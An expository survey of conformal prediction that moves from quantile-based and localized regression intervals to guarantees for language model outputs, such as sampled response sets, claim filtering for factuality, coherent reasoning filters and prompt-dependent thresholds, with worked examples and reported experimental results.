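*Conformalized quantile regression*, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, uses the score based on estimated quantiles. If the estimates are l(x) and u(x), usually at the levels α/2 and 1−α/2, the score is the larger of l(x) − y and y − u(x). With a threshold of q, the prediction interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. For example, if the estimated quantiles for a patient are 6 and 16 mmHg and q is 1, the interval runs from 5 to 17 mmHg.

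If the estimated quantiles are accurate at every input, q approaches zero with more calibration data and conditional coverage approaches 1−α. But calibration adds the same q at every input, so it cannot correct errors that differ between patients. A model that does not distinguish between steady and variable patients may estimate an interval of ±3.85 mmHg around the average response for both. This interval has 90% coverage overall, so calibration leaves it almost unchanged, and coverage for variable patients remains 80%.

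*Distributional conformal prediction*, introduced by Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu in 2021, uses an estimate F(y | x) of the probability that the answer at x is at most y. If the estimate is correct and the answer is continuous, F(Y | x) is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input. A simple score is |F(y | x) − ½|. With a correct model and α = 0.1, the threshold approaches 0.45, so the interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. If the model's distributions are too narrow, the threshold might rise to 0.48, which widens the interval to the estimated 2% and 98% quantiles.

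This correction widens intervals more where the estimated spread is larger. For a normal distribution with an estimated standard deviation of 1 mmHg, raising the cutoff from 0.45 to 0.48 increases the half-width from 1.64 to 2.05 mmHg. With an estimated standard deviation of 3 mmHg, the half-width increases from 4.93 to 6.16 mmHg. Conformalized quantile regression would add the same number of mmHg to both half-widths.

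Marginal coverage does not depend on the fitted model for either method. Conditional coverage is correct only in the limit, and only if the model learns the true quantiles or the true distribution.

Localized thresholds and adaptive scores can compensate for each other's weaknesses, and Guan compared combinations of them at a 95% coverage target. On a dataset about Facebook posts, local weighting reduced the average interval length from 1.12 to 0.66 with the residual score but left it at 0.74 with the quantile score. On a dataset about protein structure, local weighting reduced the average from 3.03 to 2.82 with the residual score but left it at about 2.65 with the quantile score. These averages include only cases for which every method gave a finite interval. Neither approach always gives shorter intervals, and these averages do not measure conditional coverage.

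### Error rates under smoothness assumptions

*A Unified Theory* compares the approaches by bounding how far conditional coverage at an input can be from 1−α. The bound is the sum of three errors, which come from learning the score, estimating a quantile with a finite calibration set, and using a threshold suited to the weighted population rather than the input itself. The table gives the order of each error for bandwidth h, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the table, δ is the error of the trained model.

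| Method | Learning the score | Estimating the quantile | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated local threshold | (nhᵈ)^(−1/2) + h | n^(−1/2) | 0 |
| Randomized local threshold | 0 | (nhᵈ)^(−1/2) | h |
| Quantile or distributional score | δ | n^(−1/2) | 0 |

The recalibrated method effectively replaces each score with its rank among the scores of its neighbours, which introduces an error in learning the score. It therefore estimates a distribution at each input, as distributional conformal prediction does, but uses a kernel and the calibration data to do so. Both localized methods have a total error of the same order.

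The number of neighbours is proportional to nhᵈ, so a smaller bandwidth reduces the term h but leaves fewer neighbours. The best bandwidth gives a total error of order n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten. The error of an adaptive score can shrink much faster if a simple model is correct, but if the model is wrong, δ does not approach zero.

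These rates assume independent draws, bounded scores, and score distributions that have no jumps at any input and no regions of very low density within their range. The score must also be close to a fixed limiting version and change little when one example changes. The bounds contain unspecified constants that depend on the distribution, so a doctor with 10,000 examples cannot calculate the coverage for a particular patient.

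Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026), in *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*, prove a bound that does not depend on the accuracy of the model. Their method takes the k calibration patients nearest to a fixed input x₀ and computes the score of each patient's answer as if the patient's input were x₀. With the residual score, this means using |Yᵢ − f(x₀)|. The ⌈(1−α)(k+1)⌉-th smallest of these scores is the threshold. Coverage at x₀, averaged over calibration sets, is at least

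1 − α − O( (k/n)^(1/d) ).

If the new answer came from the same distribution as the neighbours' answers, the usual ranking argument would give coverage of at least 1−α. Coverage therefore falls below 1−α by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of the neighbours' answers and the distribution of answers at x₀, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Bugni and colleagues show that this distance shrinks at least in proportion to the radius of the neighbourhood. They assume that the density of inputs is positive at x₀ and does not change abruptly nearby, and that the distribution of answers varies smoothly with the input at x₀. x₀ may lie on the edge of the range of inputs if the range fills a fixed share of every small ball around it.

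The constant in this bound depends on how quickly the distribution of answers changes near x₀, which the doctor does not know. With k = 19 neighbours, the fewest that give a finite interval at α = 0.05, about 5% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85% at x₀, even if all the neighbours had exactly the new patient's distribution. Using 199 neighbours reduces the standard deviation of coverage from 4.8 to 1.5 percentage points, but in two dimensions it makes the (k/n)^(1/d) term about three times as large.

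## What conformal methods guarantee about language model answers

The methods so far assume that each input has one true answer and that the user can compare every candidate answer's score with a threshold. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The number of possible texts is unlimited, so no method can score them all. Many texts can also answer the same question well, so "coverage" has no clear meaning until someone decides what the output must contain.

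Ordinary split conformal prediction works if the model only has to choose between four options. One can also build a prediction set for each next token, but coverage of single tokens does not guarantee that the whole response is correct. For free text, researchers have mainly tried two approaches. One outputs several responses and guarantees that at least one is acceptable. The other outputs a single response and deletes parts of it until what remains is likely to be true.

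### Sets of responses

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) replaces the true answer with an *admission function*, which equals 1 if a response to a given prompt is good enough and 0 if it isn't. The method samples responses until it has enough.

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is below a threshold λ₂, or if its similarity to a response already in the set is above a threshold λ₁. Otherwise, add it to the set.
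3. Stop if confidence in the set has reached a threshold λ₃, or after a maximum number of samples. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The estimated quality of a response is the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length. Confidence in the set can be measured by the highest quality among its responses, the sum of their qualities, or the number of samples drawn so far.

Suppose each sampled response is acceptable with the same known probability p, independently of the others. All k samples then fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so a 90% chance of at least one acceptable response requires 7 samples if p is 30% and 45 if p is 5%. In practice p is unknown and differs between prompts, so a conformal method has to set its thresholds by calibration.

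With three thresholds there is no single score to rank, so Quach and colleagues test combinations of thresholds from a finite list. For each combination, they count the failures f among n calibration prompts, where a failure is a prompt whose set contains no acceptable response. If the true failure rate were above α, the probability of f or fewer failures would be at most P( Bin(n, α) ≤ f ). The combination passes if this bound is at most δ. With n = 100, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a combination passes if it fails on at most 22 prompts.

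Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. Quach and colleagues therefore use part of the data to order the combinations from most to least promising. They then test the combinations in this order on the remaining data and stop at the first one that fails. A bad combination can pass only if the first bad one in the order does, which happens with probability at most δ. From those that pass, they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

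The result is a training-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, at least a fraction 1−α of future prompts receive a set containing at least one acceptable response. Like Vovk's similar binomial condition, this guarantee requires independent draws.

Quach and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, with at most 20 samples per prompt.

| Task | Model | A response is acceptable if |
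|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | A labelling program gives it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Its word overlap with a human summary is at least 0.35 on a standard measure |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the failure rate never exceeded its target. For trivia questions, stopping rules based on quality produced sets that were, on average across achievable targets, less than half as large as those from a rule that took a fixed number of samples. For the two tasks with longer texts, the fixed-number rule gave sets of similar size, but stopping on the highest quality wasted fewer samples.

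The user still has to find the acceptable response in the set. In one news example, the set contained eight summaries, and only the last, the 19th sample, counted as acceptable. Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate a further threshold for highlighting individual sentences, with a separate guarantee that, with a chosen probability, all the highlighted sentences are correct.

### Questions that sampling never answers

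In ordinary classification, a method can always reach its target by including every label, but a method that samples responses can include only those it has drawn. For some questions, none of them is acceptable. If this happens too often, no combination of thresholds passes the test of Quach and colleagues, and their method returns nothing.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate in advance which targets are out of reach. They draw K responses to each of n calibration questions and compute

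α_min = (number of questions with no acceptable response among the K) / (n+1).

Suppose that 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no acceptable response among 20 samples. Then α_min is about 15%, so the user cannot expect 90% coverage, however the method selects from these samples. The user could still aim for 80%, but the sets for the other 85% of questions must then contain an acceptable response about 94% of the time (0.80/0.85), because the sets for the first 15% never do.

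For targets within reach, Li and colleagues give each sampled response a reliability rating and keep those above a threshold. They choose the strictest threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration questions whose set has no acceptable response) / (n+1) ≤ α.

Their theorem requires α to be at least α_min, but because of the extra 1 in this rule, α must be at least α_min + 1/(n+1). The difference is negligible with 2,000 questions, but with 19 questions, three of which have no acceptable response, the lowest possible α is 20% rather than 15%.

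The experiments used six question-answering datasets, including medical and financial ones, and five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each dataset had 4,000 questions, which were randomly split in half 100 times. Coverage typically fell short of the target when α was below α_min, and it met or exceeded the target otherwise. Drawing more samples lowered α_min, but by less and less as the number grew. A stricter definition of an acceptable response raised α_min.

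### Deleting claims from one response

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make a single response less specific until it is likely to be correct. They connect this with prediction sets through *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Let y* be a reference text that contains the relevant facts, and call a response correct if y* entails it. The prediction set is then all texts that entail the response. This set contains y* exactly when the response is correct, and we never have to list its members.

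For example, more texts entail "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so the vaguer response has a larger prediction set. An empty response claims nothing, so every text entails it and its prediction set contains all texts, much as an infinite threshold gives a set of all possible answers.

To make a response less specific, the method splits it into *claims*, which are separately checkable statements, and assigns a confidence to each. It then deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below a threshold. The score of a calibration response is the lowest threshold that removes all of its false claims. This equals the highest confidence assigned to any false claim, or zero if there are none.

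Suppose a model answers a question about the physicist Marie Curie with six claims.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.96 | Yes |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | 0.93 | Yes |
| She and Pierre Curie discovered radium | 0.88 | Yes |
| She died in Paris | 0.62 | No |
| Gabriel Lippmann supervised her thesis | 0.45 | Yes |
| She was born in 1869 | 0.30 | No |

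The response's score is 0.62, the highest confidence assigned to a false claim. A threshold of 0.62 removes both false claims, but also the true claim about Lippmann.

Now suppose that the calibration set contains nine responses, including this one, and that their scores in increasing order are

0, 0, 0.21, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.74, 0.91.

For α = 0.2, the usual rule sets the threshold at the eighth smallest score (⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8), which is 0.74. If a new response has claims with confidences 0.97, 0.85, 0.80, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.40, the method keeps the first three. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.91, and the method keeps only the first claim. For α = 0.05, nine responses are too few for a finite threshold, so the method deletes every claim.

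By the usual ranking argument, the new response's score is at most the threshold of 0.74 with probability at least 80%. When it is, the threshold removes all of the response's false claims.

The 80% is the probability that the entire filtered response is true, which is a demanding standard for long responses. If ten claims remain and each is independently true with probability 98%, the probability that all ten are true is only about 82%. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee, that a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true, but they found that it retained few additional claims.

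### How much text remains

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. GPT-4 wrote the responses, split them into claims and merged the remaining claims into new text. To rate a claim, Mohri and Hashimoto sampled five more responses to the same prompt and counted how many contained the claim. They took the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. The table gives approximate results.

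| Dataset | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Search engine questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | 75% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Average correctness closely followed its target over 1,000 random splits of the responses into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. Correctness varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, as expected with so few responses in each half.

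According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), the share of claims kept depends mainly on how well the confidence ratings assess individual claims and how many false claims the model makes. We can therefore infer little from the GPT-4 results about how much text the method would remove from a newer model's responses. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes calibrating a family of output distributions for the model instead of filtering claims out of finished text.

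### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Deleting claims one at a time works less well for reasoning, where a step may depend on an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to find an unknown coordinate p from several points on a line. The solution calculates the slope in two ways and sets the results equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removes the second calculation but keeps the step that uses it. Every remaining claim is true, but a reader can no longer follow the argument.

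Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require *coherent factuality*, meaning each claim must follow from the question, the earlier claims and an agreed body of knowledge. Their method has four steps.

1. Split the response into claims and have a language model draw a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it depends on.
2. Give each claim a risk rating, which is higher for claims that are more likely to be wrong.
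3. For a given threshold, keep the claims whose risk is no higher than the threshold, and then remove any claim that depends on a deleted one.
4. For each calibration response, find how far the threshold can rise before the remaining claims stop being coherently factual. Choose the final threshold from these values by split conformal prediction.

The theory assumes that the graph contains enough links to support every claim. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used GPT-4o to draw the graphs. They acknowledge that they cannot strictly enforce this condition but report that the graphs met it in practice. On competition mathematics problems, the method achieved 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph did not meet its targets under the stricter standard.

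Stricter targets remove more true claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that this method removes up to 60% of the true claims when the risk ratings are hand-made and α is below 0.1. They replace its abrupt decisions with smooth approximations during training, so they can adjust the ratings to keep as many true claims as possible. They then use the learned ratings in the original method, which preserves its guarantee. The number of true claims kept rose by up to 141% on 202 mathematics problems and by up to 61% on FELM, a set of 710 problems from several fields.

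These are the largest improvements, but the mathematics test is small for such strict targets. At α = 0.01, the strictest level considered, calibration alone requires at least 99 of the 202 problems. About 81% of the mathematics solutions were fully correct before filtering, so a target of 80% would have required almost no filtering.

### Keeping the beginning of a solution

A simpler way to preserve the order of reasoning is to cut the solution off before its first error. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, give each step a risk rating and keep the longest initial run of steps in which no rating exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can only lengthen this run, so an error that has entered it stays in it. They choose the highest threshold for which

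(1 + number of calibration solutions with an error in the part kept) / (n+1) ≤ α.

A conformal method can limit errors by keeping only part of a language model's solution. With 99 calibration solutions and α = 0.05, it must choose what to keep so that at most four of the kept parts contain an error. The kept part of a new solution then contains an error with probability at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets and problems.

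In one of their examples, the model has to find the probability of drawing a water card after a boy loses 8 of his 90 Pokémon cards and buys 14. The model leaves out the lost cards and calculates a total of 104 instead of 96. This step has a risk rating of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method keeps only the steps before it. The model's wrong final answer has a rating of 0.000, so a filter that applied the threshold to each step separately would have kept it.

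Cheung and colleagues compared this method with one that keeps either the whole solution or none of it. At α = 0.05, cutting solutions off kept 97.2% of the steps in a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% for the all-or-nothing method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the methods kept 81.6% and 77.9%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Cheung and colleagues also found that the risk rating that best separates correct from incorrect steps does not always keep the longest part of a solution, because a single high rating on a correct early step is enough to discard everything after it.

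### What the guarantee leaves open

All the methods that delete text can satisfy their guarantees by deleting everything. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee would hold even if the confidence ratings were random numbers. In their biography test, about 25% of the original responses were correct. Deleting about 73% of the responses at random and leaving the rest unchanged would have raised this to 80%, because empty responses count as correct (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25 ≈ 0.80). That would have kept only 27% of the text. Their filter kept about half, and most biographies lost about half of their claims rather than all of them. A correctness figure is therefore informative only together with the share of text kept.

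A filtered response can also be true but not useful. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that their standard counts a logically consistent response as correct even if it does not address the question. They did not find this to be a problem in practice, because the model responses they studied were consistently attempts to answer the question.

In these guarantees, a claim counts as true if it is labelled true in the calibration data. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false, and a different choice would have changed the threshold. Cheung and colleagues likewise define errors by the annotations in their datasets, which may come from people, computer programs or another language model.

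Automatic labels can miss serious mistakes. Quach and colleagues describe an X-ray report that, by their account, placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left. Their admission function accepted the report because the 14 labels it uses do not distinguish between the two sides. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more, but very similar sentences can differ in one decisive word.

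The effect of such mistakes is easy to bound. Suppose a filter is calibrated at α = 0.1 and 5% of filtered responses contain a false claim that the labelling procedure would mark as true. The probability that a filtered response contains a false claim can then be as high as 15%. Errors in the other direction do not invalidate the guarantee. Quach and colleagues prove that it still holds if the admission function rejects some acceptable responses, as long as it never accepts an unacceptable one, although the sets become larger.

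The final text can also differ from the claims that the method checked. Mohri and Hashimoto use a language model to merge the remaining claims and assume that it follows the instruction not to add or remove any, but it might not. They suggest showing users the list of claims next to the merged text.

The new prompt has to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, so the guarantee can be lost if users start asking different kinds of question. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over prompts, and correctness can differ between topics. Quach and colleagues also exclude conversations with several turns, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. The calibration scores come from the model's responses, so a provider that replaces the model has to collect and label new responses and calibrate again. This is necessary even if the new model makes fewer mistakes, because it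 might be more confident in the ones that remain.

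## Guarantees that vary with the prompt

A filter that deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answers can meet its target error rate on average over all prompts and still fail much more often on some topics than on others. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter applies one confidence threshold to every answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that it met its overall target on short biographies but failed substantially more often for people the model had probably seen little text about during training.

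### Biographies of less-known people

Cherian and colleagues took 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each person. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model labelled each claim by comparing it with relevant Wikipedia passages. The researchers rated the claims using Mohri and Hashimoto's method of repeated sampling, and responses that contradicted a claim lowered its rating.

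A filtered biography passed if it contained at most three false claims. Cherian and colleagues chose this lenient standard because the ratings did not separate true from false claims well enough for a stricter one. Their theory allows any standard that an empty answer meets, provided that deleting claims never makes a passing answer fail.

They measured each person's popularity by views of their Wikipedia page in January 2023. About 9% of the people had at least a million views, and 1.5% had fewer than 100. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with page views. They then let the threshold depend on page views, using the regression of Gibbs and colleagues that includes the new case. The failure rate now matched the target at every level of popularity, because the filter kept more claims about popular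 people and fewer about obscure ones.

The threshold in this experiment was a cubic polynomial in the number of views. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage for reweightings of that form, but the accurate coverage within each popularity band is an empirical result. The least popular band contained only about 130 people.

### Letting the stated probability vary

A fixed correctness target can leave very little text on difficult topics. Cherian and colleagues therefore also describe *level-adaptive conformal prediction*, which fixes how much text to keep and lets the probability of correctness vary. For example, a user might want to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. The filter then outputs the claims it kept with a stated probability that they are all true, which is high for easy prompts and lower for hard ones.

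One of their examples is the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that doctors typically recommend the vaccine for adults aged 50 and older, in two doses two to six months apart, once in a lifetime. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had to delete almost the whole answer to reach 90%. The level-adaptive filter kept nearly all of it, with a stated probability of 63%. The two filters used different confidence ratings, so some of this improvement may come from a better rating.

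In their experiment on medical questions, the method had four steps.

1. Run the filter at many different levels on training data. For each of a further set of prompts, record the highest probability of correctness at which at least 70% of the claims survive.
2. Fit a regression that predicts, from features of a prompt and its answer, a probability low enough to keep 70% of the claims for about 85% of similar prompts. Raise predictions below 50% to 50%, and lower those above 90% to 90%. The result is the stated probability p(x).
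3. On separate calibration data, fit a threshold that depends on the same kinds of features. The regression uses the pinball loss as before, but each example now has its own error rate, 1 − p(Xᵢ), instead of a common α.
4. Delete the claims in the new answer whose confidence is below its threshold, and output the rest with the stated probability p(x).

The argument of Gibbs and colleagues still works with these individual error rates. For every function f in the class used for the regression,

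E[ f(X) · ( 1{all remaining claims are true} − p(X) ) ] = 0.

The equality is exact because the method randomizes the threshold slightly. Now let f be 1 for prompts that belong to a group G and have a stated probability in a band I, such as 60% to 65%, and 0 for all others. If the class contains this function, then

P( all remaining claims are true | X ∈ G, p(X) ∈ I ) = E[ p(X) | X ∈ G, p(X) ∈ I ].

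Cherian and colleagues compare this with a calibrated weather forecast, where it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Each prompt corresponds to a day, and a fully correct answer to rain. The groups make the condition stricter. Checking each season separately, for example, would reveal a forecaster who is right on average over the year but predicts too much rain in summer and too little in winter.

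The regression has to include the bands. If the class contains only constants, the formula guarantees only that the average stated probability equals the overall share of correct answers. Cherian and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which the score is unrelated to the input, while the stated probability varies with the input and averages 50%. The regression gives every case the same threshold, so coverage is about 50% whether the stated probability is 27% or 73%. Adding the stated probability to the class was enough to make coverage closely match it.

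### Learning a better confidence rating

A filter with a perfect confidence rating would delete only false claims. To get a better rating, Cherian and colleagues combine several existing ones with adjustable weights θ. Their method, *conditional boosting*, chooses the weights that keep the most claims on held-out prompts while the threshold still satisfies the coverage condition for every function in the class.

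The usual way to find such weights is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes θ in the direction that most improves the result. This requires derivatives, but the number of retained claims changes in jumps as θ varies, so the method replaces the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. The threshold also depends on θ, because changing θ changes the ratings and therefore the calibration scores.

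In ordinary split conformal prediction, the threshold is one of the calibration scores. A tiny change in θ that does not alter the order of the scores moves the threshold by exactly as much as it moves this one score. With d functions in the regression, the fitted threshold function usually passes through d of the scores. If B is the set of these d examples, the threshold at x is

τ(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ Φ_B⁻¹ S_B(θ),

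where Φ(x) lists the values of the d functions at x, Φ_B is the matrix of their values at the examples in B, and S_B(θ) contains the scores of those examples. Small changes in θ normally leave B unchanged, so the derivative of τ(x) is the same expression with S_B(θ) replaced by its derivative.

Learning the weights does not affect the guarantee, because the final calibration uses separate data. The constraint imposed during learning does affect the intervals, however. In a simulation where the noise increased steeply with one input variable, an earlier method that required only marginal coverage sometimes gave shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the noise was greatest. Conditional boosting kept coverage almost constant.

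### Results on medical questions

Cherian and colleagues tested both methods on MedLFQA, a collection of several thousand health questions from four sources. They used about 1,400 questions to learn the weights and the stated probabilities, then randomly split the rest 100 times into 2,354 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts. An answer passed only if no false claims remained.

At a fixed level of 90%, the filter kept an average of 39% of claims with the learned rating and 24% with the rating based on repeated sampling. When the level varied with the question, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims for most questions. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and in each five-point band the share of correct answers was close to the stated probability.

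The lower end of this range is partly a result of the design, since step 2 raises any prediction below 50% to 50%. For the hardest questions, the filter may therefore have to delete more than 30% of the claims. Retention is a target for the regression, and no theorem guarantees it. In the biography experiment, the method could rarely give a probability above 50% when it allowed no false claims.

The regression included indicators for the bands and for the source of each question, but not for combinations of the two. The theorem therefore guarantees that stated probabilities are correct on average within each band and within each source. It does not guarantee this for, say, medication questions with a stated probability between 60% and 65%. Including every combination would provide that guarantee, but Cherian and colleagues warn that a large class slows the computation and can reduce the number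 of claims kept.

The close agreement is also an average over 100 random splits, but a user has only one calibration set. Suppose a band contains a tenth of the 2,354 calibration prompts and has its own threshold. At a stated probability of 63%, the actual share of correct answers would then vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

In this experiment, a claim counts as true only if GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also wrote the answers, judged that a reference answer supported it. A correct claim that the reference answer does not mention therefore counts as false, which makes the filter stricter than necessary. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 of the questions, but other language models wrote many of the rest.

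### Sets of answers with a threshold for each prompt

A varying threshold can also help when the output is a set of sampled answers that should contain at least one correct answer. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) introduces a method for this called Conditional Factuality Control. A verifier model rates each sampled answer, with lower ratings being better. The score of a calibration prompt is the lowest rating among its correct answers, so a threshold at or above this score keeps at least one of them. The regression of Gibbs and colleagues then predicts a threshold from features of the prompt and the sampled answers. Harder prompts get looser thresholds so that the coverage target can stay the same for all prompts.

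They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each problem, and the threshold was a quadratic function of the answers' average rating. The table shows results for a target of 90%, with the problems sorted by this average and split into five equal groups.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
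| One threshold | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.36 |
| Regression without the conformal correction | 90.1% | 86.1% | 2.22 |
| Conditional Factuality Control | 90.3% | 86.4% | 2.23 |
| Same, with shortened sets | 90.2% | 86.4% | 1.49 |
| Best-rated answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

A threshold that depends on the prompt greatly improves coverage of the hardest problems. Almost all of this improvement also occurs without the conformal correction, whose main benefit here is its theoretical guarantee. The simplest method, which takes the single answer that the verifier rated highest, did best on this task and was correct for 96.4% of problems. The correction helped more in a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, where coverage in the worst group was 57.4% with one threshold, 84.3% with the uncorrected regression and 88.7% with the full method.

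The main theorem carries over the guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues for reweighted populations to the set of all answers that pass the threshold. The shortened version goes through the accepted answers in the order the model produced them and stops at the best-rated one, so it can discard a correct answer that came later. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, shortening the set lowered coverage from 79.6% to 76.2% at a target of 80%.

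The theorem also requires that enough prompts have at least one correct answer among their samples. In their simulations, Ye and colleagues give a prompt without a correct sample a score of 1, the largest possible threshold. A threshold of 1 then counts as a success in the proof, although the set contains no correct answer. This probably explains why, on TriviaQA, coverage in the worse of the two groups was only 76.3% at a target of 80%, even though the regression had a separate threshold for the hardest 7.5% or so of questions. Three versions of the method gave this same figure, as one would expect if about 24% of the hard questions had no correct sample.

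A second theorem gives a training-conditional guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data. Ye and colleagues call this conditional coverage, but it still averages over all prompts. The theorem also requires a smoothness assumption and an unspecified constant. In the simulations they set δ = 0.90, which by the theorem's formula would guarantee the result for only 10% of calibration sets. The proof also has a gap. It adds a penalty to the regression but relies on the theorem for unpenalized regression for average coverage, and a penalty generally shifts coverage.

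### Rescaling the scores

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, keep a single conformal threshold but change the scale on which it applies, much like dividing a residual by an estimate of the noise. The filter keeps claims with low uncertainty ratings. A calibration answer's score is the lowest uncertainty rating of any false claim in it.

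1. On the first part of the calibration data, train a small neural network to predict a quantile τ(x) of this score from an embedding of the prompt.
2. On the second part, divide each score by τ(x) and compute one conformal threshold q from the results.
3. For a new prompt, keep the claims whose uncertainty is at most q × τ(x).

If q is 1.1, for example, a prompt with τ(x) = 0.2 gets a threshold of 0.22, and one with τ(x) = 0.4 gets a threshold of 0.44.

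The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage. It holds for any positive function τ that does not depend on the second part of the data. This includes a constant τ, which gives the same filter as a single threshold. Any improvement for particular kinds of prompt therefore depends on how well the network predicts and must be checked by experiment.

Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, and GPT-4o labelled the claims. The table shows coverage for texts by Gemma-3 12B at a target of 80%, averaged over 100 random splits. The last column uses a separate threshold for each category, which requires knowing the new prompt's category.

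| Category | One threshold | Rescaled scores | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Books | 86.1% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The average distance from 80% fell from 6.45 to 0.85 percentage points. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 3.60 to 0.87 points. Conditional boosting, which used the category labels, had average distances of 2.12 and 1.63 points for the two models. However, its coverage was above 80% in every category, so it deleted more than it needed to.

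For Mistral 7B, the standard deviation of a category's coverage across splits rose from about 3.7 points with one threshold to 5.7 with rescaled scores, so coverage in a single split can be further from these averages. The test also suits the method, because the embeddings form well-separated clusters for the eight categories, and the network can recognize a prompt's category without seeing its label. The results do not show whether coverage is even among prompts within a category, such as those about famous and obscure artworks.

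Rescaling evened out coverage by moving deletions from categories with too much coverage to those with too little. But for both models, the filter deleted about 80% of the correct claims with or without rescaling, even though the coverage target was only 80%.

### A fixed level or a varying one

A user who cannot check the answers needs a fixed level. A clinic that gives filtered answers directly to patients and accepts errors in at most 10% of them needs 90% in every group it cares about, even if many answers become very short. A 63% probability that an answer is free of errors is too low for the clinic, even if it is stated correctly. For this reason, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, consider varying levels unsuitable for high-stakes uses.

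Their own method applies Mondrian calibration to claim filtering and fixes the level at 1−α in each group, such as a type of medical question. To keep more text, they combine several language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true, and they judge claims together. They add claims from most to least likely as long as the product of the estimated probabilities stays above a threshold. If the estimates are 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.62, the products are 0.96, 0.89, 0.79 and 0.49, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps three claims. Calibration sets the threshold, so the guarantee holds even if the estimates are wrong or the claims are not independent.

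A varying level is more useful to someone who can act on the number. A doctor might use an answer with a stated probability of 85% as a first draft and look up every claim in one with 55%. If the guarantee holds in each band of stated probability, the doctor can also set a minimum of 80%. At least 80% of the answers that meet this fixed level are fully correct on average, and the doctor has to find another source for the rest of the questions.

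Both approaches require someone to choose the groups. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) compares ordinary calibration with multicalibration on biographies written by Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. Its results suggest that using group features can make confidence ratings better calibrated, even for users who do not need equal performance across groups.

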